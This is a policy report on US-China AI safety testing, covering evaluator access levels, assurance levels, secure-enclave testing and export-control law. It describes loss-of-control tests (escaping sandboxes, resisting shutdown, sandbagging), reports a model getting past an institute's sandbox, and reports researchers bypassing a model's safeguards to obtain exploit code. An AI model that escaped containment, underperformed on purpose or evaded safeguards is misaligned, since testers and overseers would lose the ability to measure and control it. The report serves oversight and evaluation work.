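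Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's Chinese-language account adds that Trump named super intelligence, agriculture and energy as fields for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions testing. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

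The larger claims came from remarks to the press. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but nobody announced what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be important, but an institute that tests commercial models could not check whether armed forces kept it.

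As of 21 November, a third country could point to an official dialogue, an official incident channel and an American minister's stated expectation about testing. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' preview of the talks. A host country could therefore wait a long time for the two governments to set a threshold.

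### Whether American standards are a trade barrier

Some Chinese critics suspect that safety standards exist partly to keep their companies out of foreign markets. Dong argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that shield chosen firms and make export controls look respectable. She says that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and that access to the most advanced models depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American closed models as inseparable from the interests of the companies that sell them.

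Recent events give this some support. According to World Journal, the US government briefly barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June. Foreign customers had no part in that decision. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers pace their work, and combined the idea with blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead. Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing was likely to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits. TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

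The complaint also has a technical version, which seems to me the stronger reason for an institute to worry. If a standard requires developers to monitor accounts, release a model in stages and withdraw it when something goes wrong, a closed model can pass, but an open-weight model will fail however well it performs in the tests, because its developer doesn't control the copies. A health ministry that adopted such a standard might think it was choosing safer models when it was only choosing models sold in a particular way.

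Chinese officials acknowledge that open-weight models have real weaknesses. TC260 says that people may remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy at once. The World Internet Conference report, which has many Chinese contributors, calls for the ability to roll back or shut down the most dangerous systems, which is hard to reconcile with unrestricted downloads. TC260 is just as critical of closed models because users can't see their rules and outsiders have difficulty auditing them.

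An institute can answer much of the objection by testing each model in the form in which people will use it. That includes copies of open-weight models with their refusals removed, and closed models with the company's filters in place. The report should list any filters the testers could not inspect. An open-weight model might still do worse on misuse, but anyone could check why. Such tests don't automatically favour American companies. In the 19 incidents the British institute recorded, the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past one of the same institute's testing sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model.

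Dong's proposal is close to what a third country could offer. She wants third parties to run repeatable tests, with scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore deciding together which capabilities to test. She accepts that there would still be disputes over where to draw red lines and where the test data comes from. The institute should therefore invite Chinese specialists to help write the tasks rather than only comment on a finished set. It may also have to consider which body issues the standard. China wants the United Nations to play the main role in global AI governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), and could object to a standard from a body that doesn't include it.

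### Whether Chinese rules test political conformity

The opposite objection is that a Chinese safety test measures loyalty to the state. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, endangers national unity or damages the country's image. According to OhmyNews, the TC260 framework includes several items that American documents lack, including threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". TC260's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

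The binding rules govern public services inside mainland China, where every foreign company that sells a product has to follow local law, and nobody is asking a third country to adopt them. But the rules can also affect models used abroad. A developer that trains a model to pass the Chinese content tests may publish the parameters with the same refusals and political slant. The ministry would have a fair reason to measure this, particularly if it planned to use the model for public information or in schools.

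Defenders of the Chinese rules can also point out that other governments care about the politics of AI. Under a US executive order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order applies to government purchases, while the Chinese rules govern what companies may offer to anyone. Still, it suggests that the United States and China would each bring a political test to a joint standard, and that neither would accept the other's.

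The institute can leave out the political items without damaging the rest, because TC260's warnings about deceptive models and autonomous cyber attacks do not depend on its views about ideology. It could cite those warnings individually rather than adopt the whole framework. It could report political refusals and slant separately, describing them without setting a pass mark, and let each government decide whether they matter.

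A pass under the Chinese content rules, though, is not evidence about frontier risks, because a model can satisfy the Chinese regulator on political questions and still be very good at breaking into computers. Washington has a fair complaint on this point. Dong concedes that, from the American side, even a sincere safety pledge offers little reassurance without outside verification.

### The narrowest standard the documents support

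The institute could start with two risks, autonomous cyber attack and loss of control during a task. TC260, the Shanghai framework, the European code and the American developers' frameworks all cover both, although the American frameworks define loss of control in different ways. Bessent also cited uncontrollable agents and cyber threats from non-state actors as subjects for the two sides to discuss, and Zhao considers them among the most practical starting points for cooperation.

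For cyber attack, testers would measure how often a model completes an attack of several steps on a simulated network without human help. For loss of control, they would record specific acts:

- leaving the test environment
- taking permissions that nobody gave it
- interfering with a shutdown
- performing worse on purpose when it detects a test

The institute would give every developer's model the same tasks, before release if possible. The report would list the scores and describe the test conditions but set no pass mark, because no common threshold exists.

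The standard could still contain one small obligation to act. If a model reached a real system outside the test, the institute would stop the run and tell the developer and the developer's home government. With the developer's consent, it could tell the other government too. This would suit the incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September, although a third country has no place in that channel yet. The published summaries also don't define an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Both governments might accept a definition that covers an AI agent acting without permission on a system outside its test, since their specialists already warn about this.

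The two sides could take up biological and chemical weapons next. Most of the documents cover them, and the Shanghai laboratory has already published test questions. But the most informative questions and answers can help someone build a weapon, so governments will be slower to share them than a simulated computer network. Harmful content would have to come later still, except perhaps for material that nearly every country bans, such as images of child sexual abuse.

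A standard this narrow would let the health ministry compare how its two models behave as agents, which matters if they will have access to hospital systems. The ministry would still need its own limit for hospital use, and would have to test how often each model invents something in a patient's record. TC260 puts such errors at the top of its list of model risks, but the American developers' frameworks include no threshold for them.

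## Matching the level of model access to the question

How much the institute can conclude about the risk of cyber attacks or loss of control depends on its access to the model. A tester with a customer's account can report that a model did not break into a simulated network. The tester needs more access from the developer to find out whether the model was incapable of breaking in or the company's filters stopped it.

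Researchers usually sort access into three kinds. With black-box access, testers can only send a model requests and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also work with its parameters and watch its internal activity. Grey-box access is anything in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme and counts the information a developer shares and the time it allows as separate parts of access. An institute that has to negotiate each permission needs a more detailed list.

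### From a customer's account to the company's files

Anyone can use the public service, and it suits questions about the product as customers get it, such as how often it invents an allergy in a patient's record or whether it refuses a plain request to write malware. The health ministry could answer many of its questions this way. But when the model refuses a request, testers cannot see what it could have done, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few attempts for a reliable result. The model is also already on sale, so testers can discover a danger only after customers have been exposed to it. The developer risks little beyond an embarrassing report.

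A special account has reduced safeguards. The developer may switch off its filters or supply a "helpful-only" version, which never had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can use the account to measure the model's capability and, by running the same tasks on an ordinary account, estimate how much of that capability the safeguards block. The developer can open such an account before release. However, testers can try only some of the many ways to ask a model for the same thing, so a low score may mean that they never found the right prompt. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. A special account is also riskier for the developer than an ordinary one, because anyone who steals or misuses it has a model that will help with an attack.

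Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers often show customers only a summary. The raw trace can show that a model worked out the next step of an attack and then declined to take it, or that it recognised that it was being tested. This helps testers distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability. The trace is an incomplete record, however, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. Developers worry that a rival could obtain the traces and train its own model on them.

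Permission to fine-tune lets testers train the model further on examples they choose. This can undo refusals and bring out abilities that no prompt reached, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. If the fine-tuned model still fails at a task, someone with better training data might yet make it succeed. Developers who allow fine-tuning may also reveal the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the correct command in an attack has a 2% chance of coming next, twenty samples will miss it about two times in three, but a tester who can see the probabilities will find it at once. The risks for the developer are that the testers' data and notes would help an attacker, and that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its token probabilities.

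With the full parameters, testers can read and alter the model's internal activity while it runs. They can look for internal signs of dishonesty and uncover dangerous abilities that testing through inputs and outputs misses. They can't use the parameters to assess the filters and account checks around the model, or the company's other models. A developer that keeps its parameters private would lose its main asset if a copy leaked. Charnock and colleagues suggest lowering that risk by letting testers work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the parameters on the company's servers.

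With access to staff and internal records, outside testers can learn whether a company followed its own release rules and what its own testers found. A company also runs many versions of its models at once, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can show a flagship product to be well controlled but miss a riskier internal tool. Even a short statement from the company can help. OpenAI, for example, told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. But a statement is only as reliable as the people who make it, and records have a similar limit, since a company that wants to deceive testers can hold some back. Giving testers this access also puts the company's trade secrets at risk. Testers who work with several developers may carry know-how from one to another, which would be a particular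 fear at an institute that tests American and Chinese rivals.

Time limits what testers can do at any level of access. The European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run ready-made tests, but they can rarely design new ones, or fine-tune a model and repeat the tests that went wrong.

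### Assurance levels

Access determines what testers can do, but a foreign government reading their report wants to know how much to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an auditor's confidence in a conclusion about a company. That conclusion may be favourable or unfavourable, so a high level does not by itself mean that the model did well.

| Level | Access to models | Access to the company | Duration | Rough cost |
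|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Special account with several versions, filters that testers can switch off, reasoning traces and token scores | Written statements, a few documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems, with every safeguard removable | Safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | Months | $1 million or more |
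| AAL-3, high | Full parameters of all models | Authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Full parameters, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they take most of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own evaluations, so they can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 would expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume that a company, or a state behind it, is actively cheating. Brundage and colleagues think that checking a US-China agreement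 on baseline safety standards may eventually require AAL-4, and they compare it with the verification of arms control treaties.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a budget of $10 million, the same as the American centre's, would pay for between 16 and 33 audits at AAL-1, or at most ten at AAL-2, if the institute spent it on nothing else.

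The assurance levels correspond only loosely to the list of permissions. The public service alone is not enough for AAL-1. A special account with reasoning traces provides the model access for AAL-1, and fine-tuning belongs roughly with AAL-2. AAL-3 requires access to the full parameters and much more. Testers who download a Chinese open-weight model have AAL-3 access to that model but may have no access to the company. They could make very confident statements about the model but would have no basis for an assurance level covering its developer.

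AAL-1 would be enough to start the narrow standard on cyber attack and loss of control. The standard has no pass mark, so a developer has less to gain by cheating than if a score could keep its product off the market. If the two governments ever attach a threshold to the results, the institute will need deeper access to the companies.

Charnock and colleagues offer a simpler scale that may help in negotiations. The European code provides for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues believe these three terms correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each with a matching amount of information. Developers that have signed the code needn't accept this reading, but the institute can use it as a starting point.

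### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

The institute will usually be able to test Chinese models in more depth and American models earlier. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's parameters, testers can fine-tune it, remove its refusals and study its internal activity without permission and for as long as they like. But a warning after release may come too late to prevent misuse, and the testers know only what the company has published about how it trained the model.

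An American developer can give testers access to a closed model weeks before release, but it can also refuse or offer only a few days with a special account. The institute therefore has to ask closed developers for deeper access, and open-weight developers for an early copy of the model and some records.

The institute could keep this unequal access from distorting a comparison by publishing results for both models at the deepest level of access they share and reporting any further work on the Chinese model separately.

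### Whether China is closing its best models

Several reports in 2026 suggested that China would end open releases of its most capable models, which would remove the institute's easiest form of access. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described talks between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. A week later, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. But in August, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi had called for both openness and control in the same speech, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

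The proposal that followed does not fully support MacCarthy's prediction. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences that would let exports go ahead as soon as a company reports them, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The same article cites a state broadcaster's social media account, which said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the interim rules and completed open releases.

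The draft would still let the government stop a release. It covers the parameters of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or counts as world-leading. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that in October only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, were above the size threshold and none were above the training threshold. But "world-leading" could mean ranking in the global top ten on a single measure, such as safety or the number of requests a model handles, which would give officials wide discretion. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

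Some companies changed their approach before any rule was final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the parameters. This may have little to do with the draft, because Alibaba first kept its top model closed around April. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* interpreted this as company strategy, since DeepSeek and others continued to publish their models' parameters. Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 in August. The evidence up to early December therefore shows that one large developer is withholding its best model's parameters and the government is preparing the means to restrict other developers, but there is no general requirement to keep models closed.

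Ding and Anderson also found that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a company weakens a model before publishing its parameters, testers can examine the public copy in depth but cannot learn anything certain about the stronger version inside the company. They could fine-tune the public copy to see how easily the missing skills return, but they would need the developer's consent to test the original.

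If the developers of the best Chinese models stopped releasing the weights, the institute would need consent from Chinese as well as American developers for anything beyond a customer's account. The commerce ministry has said that the new controls would not cover access through an online service, so black-box tests of the public product could continue. White-box tests would need an agreement and possibly an export licence. But Chinese developers could then offer tests before release and fix faults afterwards on the same terms as American ones. Until then, the institute should download and keep each important open model when it appears.

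### Where to run the test

A closed developer will usually prefer to keep the model on its own servers and let testers connect from outside. It can still offer more than black-box access, through an interface that allows fine-tuning or shows internal activity without releasing the parameters. But the developer may be able to record the test questions. If it trains its next model on them, the score will rise without the model becoming any safer. The institute can ask the developer to promise not to keep records, but it would have difficulty checking whether the developer kept that promise.

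Running a model on the institute's own servers keeps the questions private and lets testers repeat a test whenever they want. This is the obvious choice for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model would have to hand over its parameters and trust the institute's security, and its home state might have to license the transfer. The institute would also be solely responsible for containing the model, and containment can fail, as it did when Kimi K3 got past one of the British institute's sandboxes.

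A protected computing environment is meant to remove the need for either side to hand over its secrets. It uses a secure enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware seals off even from the people who operate the machine. A test would run roughly like this:

1. The institute and the developer agree on the program that will run the test and on what may leave the enclave, such as scores alone. Both inspect the program's code.
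2. A data centre loads the program into the enclave.
3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program. Each side checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the code it approved.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted parameters and the institute sends in the encrypted test questions. Only the approved program can unlock them.
5. The program runs the model on the questions and scores the answers.
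6. The agreed results come out, and the program erases everything else.

The institute can test the model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer the questions. This would be most valuable in testing for biological weapons risks, where both the parameters and the questions would be dangerous if malicious people obtained them.

Brundage and colleagues mention one pilot, in which OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried its PySyft system with Anthropic and the British institute in enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. By January 2026 the partners had used it only on small systems that were not in commercial service. The pilot is encouraging, but a large model would be much harder to handle. Storing two trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and running the model would take more. The protection would also have to cover all the traffic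 between the chips. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves also require every party to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before they can be relied on for large computations.

Both sides would still have to trust several things. The chipmaker vouches for the signature in step 3, so a Chinese developer using H100s would have to trust an American company. A flaw in the chip or the approved program could leak secrets, and so could someone with physical access to the machine. The institute would also need proof that the developer had sent the model it plans to release. An enclave stops outsiders from looking in, but it doesn't by itself stop an AI agent from getting out, so a cyber test would also need the usual sandbox. If testers had agreed to receive only scores, they might never learn what happened when an agent did something strange inside the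 enclave.

For now, the workable arrangement is for the institute to test closed models on the developer's servers and open models on its own. Developers can record the questions sent to their servers, but the institute can limit the damage by writing new questions regularly and keeping some back for later models.

### An example: help with a cyber attack

Suppose a financial regulator asks whether a closed American model would give a criminal with modest skills real help in hacking into a bank. The institute builds a simulated bank network and hides text in it that only a successful intruder could read, so a computer can score each attempt. The figures that follow are invented.

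The testers start with an ordinary customer account and make 20 attempts, all of which fail. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance is above 5% for any *p* below about 14%, so the testers cannot rule out a success rate of 13%. At a 14% success rate, a criminal who made ten attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers would need roughly 300 straight failures to rule out success rates above 1%, and the account may not allow that many attempts.

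Even with more attempts, the testers wouldn't know why the model failed. With a special account, they can switch off the filters and use a helpful-only version of the model. If 8 of 20 attempts then succeed, the model has the ability and the safeguards were blocking it. The testers should then return to the ordinary account and measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

If all 20 attempts fail again, the testers can look for the cause in the reasoning traces. These may show that the model misread a tool's output, which the testers can fix, or that it stopped on purpose. The testers could then fine-tune the model on practice break-ins. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) stresses that practice tasks must be separate from the scored ones, because otherwise the score will overstate the model's ability. If the model still fails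 after this work, the regulator has a much better reason to believe its ability is low.

None of these scores measures how much a model helps a person. A model that can't finish a break-in alone might still explain each error message to a beginner until the beginner succeeds. To measure that, the institute would recruit two groups with similar skills, give one the model and the other only an internet search engine, and compare how far they get in the simulated network. The British institute's approach includes this method, called human uplift testing. It takes weeks and careful design but doesn't require access to the model's parameters. The British institute also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so testing on one simulated bank would not be enough.

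For this question, the institute should ask for several weeks with a special account that has the filters off and shows raw reasoning traces, and use an ordinary account alongside it. It should insist on fine-tuning access if it plans to publish a low score as reassurance. It would need the full parameters mainly if it suspected that the model was hiding its ability. If the model is open-weight, the institute should include fine-tuning in the test from the start.

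If the developer grants only black-box access, the report has to be worded narrowly. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a three-week test of this sort, that there was "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The regulator would still not know whether the model could help with familiar attacks, which may be all a criminal needs, or occasionally help with novel ones. It also wouldn't know what the model could do after fine-tuning, or whether it had deliberately underperformed. A bad result is easier to rely on. If testers using the public service get the model to break into the simulated bank, and have made sure that it hadn't simply memorised the solution, the regulator can conclude that the model is capable of the attack without any deeper access.

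## Obtaining legal permission from the developer's home state

A developer's home government can forbid it from giving the institute what it asks for, even if the developer is willing. The United States used this power against one company's models in June 2026, and China is drafting rules that would give its officials a similar power. Neither country has a permit designed for foreign safety testers, so the institute has to work within laws on trade, data and espionage.

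### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch the company worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers to try to break through Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had also approved the release.

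Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before it could export either model "to any destination worldwide" or provide it to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all users, including Americans.

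Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the American export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

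The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, but at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations.

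The order resulted from the kind of finding that testers are supposed to produce. Prior testing and, if the Miami Herald's source is right, prior approval did not protect Anthropic from the order. If a third-country institute finds a way past an American model's safeguards, the US government could respond by cutting off foreign access, including the institute's own. Developers know this and may hesitate to let foreigners look for such faults.

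### What counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something that previously didn't require one. Kessler told the committee that other departments review licence applications but do not necessarily review these letters. A foreign institute may therefore get no warning.

The letter cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows controls on products that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but says that a worldwide licence requirement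 on these grounds was unprecedented.

The order also relied on the concept of a deemed export. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An American company that shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its California office has therefore exported it to China under US law. The equivalent abroad is a deemed re-export, so a Singaporean institute that shows the same technology to a Chinese employee has re-exported it to China. A Chinese employee who had since become a permanent resident of Singapore would apparently count as Singaporean.

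A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Handing over a model's parameters probably qualifies, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It is much less certain that answering a foreigner's prompt does. The user never sees the parameters, the design or the source code, and BIS has said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

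The best argument on the government's side is that access to a model could give away part of the technology through distillation, in which someone collects a huge number of the model's answers and trains another model on them. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude ordinary finished software, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, work back from it to the source code.

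The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another way export controls could apply, in which a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory, but the theory could matter a great deal to an institute that tests whether models help with weapons, because the answers that worry testers most are also the most likely to contain such information.

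An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew it a week later. The bureau has since claimed more authority over remote access through its November chip rule, which covers remote use of chips. WilmerHale calls this a significant exception to the earlier advice on cloud computing.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule also removed the control list's entry for AI model parameters. Officials could still require a licence by sending another letter, so an institute could start a test without needing a licence and need one within days.

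American export rules do not cover software that its developer has already distributed widely, so testers can normally use an American open-weight model without a licence. For closed models, the list of 26 June is a useful precedent because it named organisations and covered their foreign employees. An institute could ask for a place on any future list before it needs one, and ask that the approval cover Chinese employees by name or role. The organisations approved in June were American, though, so approving a foreign institute would go beyond that precedent.

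The institute should also check its own software for indirect use of controlled models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that an organisation's internal tools may send requests to a restricted model without staff having chosen it. Testers often use one model to grade another's answers. If the grader were an American model that the US government had just restricted, the institute's tests of Chinese models would stop too.

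### Access that closes without an order

Britain's experience suggests that a government can restrict access just by asking. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and limited it to American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the limit in a September letter. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every American developer.

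On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

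The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government announced the same month that its testers had the newest models. In early December, OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

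The evidence is stronger for the limit on Mythos 5.1 than for the wider request. Anthropic and the institute both stated the limit in writing, although Anthropic did not say whether the company or the government had chosen it. The evidence for the wider request comes from unnamed officials, and The Indian Express notes that British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more broadly.

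Even so, an informal request can be harder for an institute to deal with than a licence requirement, because there is no application to file and no decision to challenge in court. The developers can refuse, but they have reasons not to. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary framework in the June executive order. Mayer Brown describes another developer that, at the government's request, released a new model in June only to a small group of trusted partners, after sharing their names with officials.

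A host government has one remedy, which is to complain. Narayan, the British AI minister, said his confidence about access came from conversations his government had held. Seventeen days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. A smaller ally might wait longer, or never hear why a developer had stopped replying. The host should seek a written assurance from Washington that any American review will end by a fixed date. The executive order's 30-day limit is a reasonable starting point, since American officials have already accepted it for their own early access.

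### Chinese controls on technology

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that its commerce and science ministries keep under the Foreign Trade Law. Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list, and they need a licence for anything on the restricted list. The Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration also require a company to get preliminary approval before it holds substantive negotiations about a restricted technology, so a Chinese developer might need Beijing's permission before it could discuss the terms of a test with a foreign institute. The ministries have 30 working days to decide.

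The ministries' October draft, which was open for comment until 15 November, would add AI technologies to the catalogue, according to ITHome. The main question under the draft is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, which Xinhua published, online access is outside the controls, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export. A developer can get an automatic licence for such an installation if the risk is fairly easy to control, for instance on its own overseas cloud.

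This suggests that the developer of an unreleased Chinese model could install it on its own cloud servers in the host country and let the testers connect, rather than give the institute the parameters. The developer could still let them fine-tune the model or view its internal activity, although the ministry has not said whether that much access would change the legal position.

Automatic licences would also be available for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. A safety test could plausibly count as either, but the ministry does not mention safety testing in its explanation. The ministry also promises extra help with technology exports that WAICO members need for joint training, technology sharing and rule-making. Singapore would have to weigh that benefit against Washington's reported warning about joining WAICO.

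An interim rule has applied since 16 October. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, ITHome reports. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is listed, so a cautious developer will probably register a test or decline it.

Cyber tests will probably cause the most difficulty. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether these entries cover only specialised tools or also general-purpose models that can do the same work. If a Chinese developer removed a model's refusals so that the institute could measure how well the model attacks a simulated network, the developer might fear that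 it was exporting a banned technology. Autonomous cyber attack is one of the two risks in the institute's proposed first standard, so the institute should ask the ministry about this early.

Technologies with both civilian and military uses come under a separate export-control system, according to the MOFCOM announcement that revised the catalogue in 2025. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers both shipments out of the country and Chinese citizens who provide controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals. The rule on citizens is close to the American idea of a deemed export. A Chinese employee in Singapore might break the law by explaining a controlled technique to a colleague in the same office.

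### Test logs and interviews in China

China's data laws may restrict sending test logs abroad. A company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data". The Chinese internet regulator defines this broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). However, under rules from March 2024, a company need not treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told it to, directly or in a published notice.

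A log that contains only the institute's questions and the model's answers is unlikely to need an assessment. If the log includes real users' conversations, China's rules on personal information may apply. Records of how the company trained the model are riskier, since they may describe controlled technology as well as sensitive data.

The need for permission can also depend on who receives the test results. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A testing institute is not obviously such a body, but a financial regulator that can fine banks might be. A Chinese developer could therefore object if the institute planned to pass raw logs to such a regulator.

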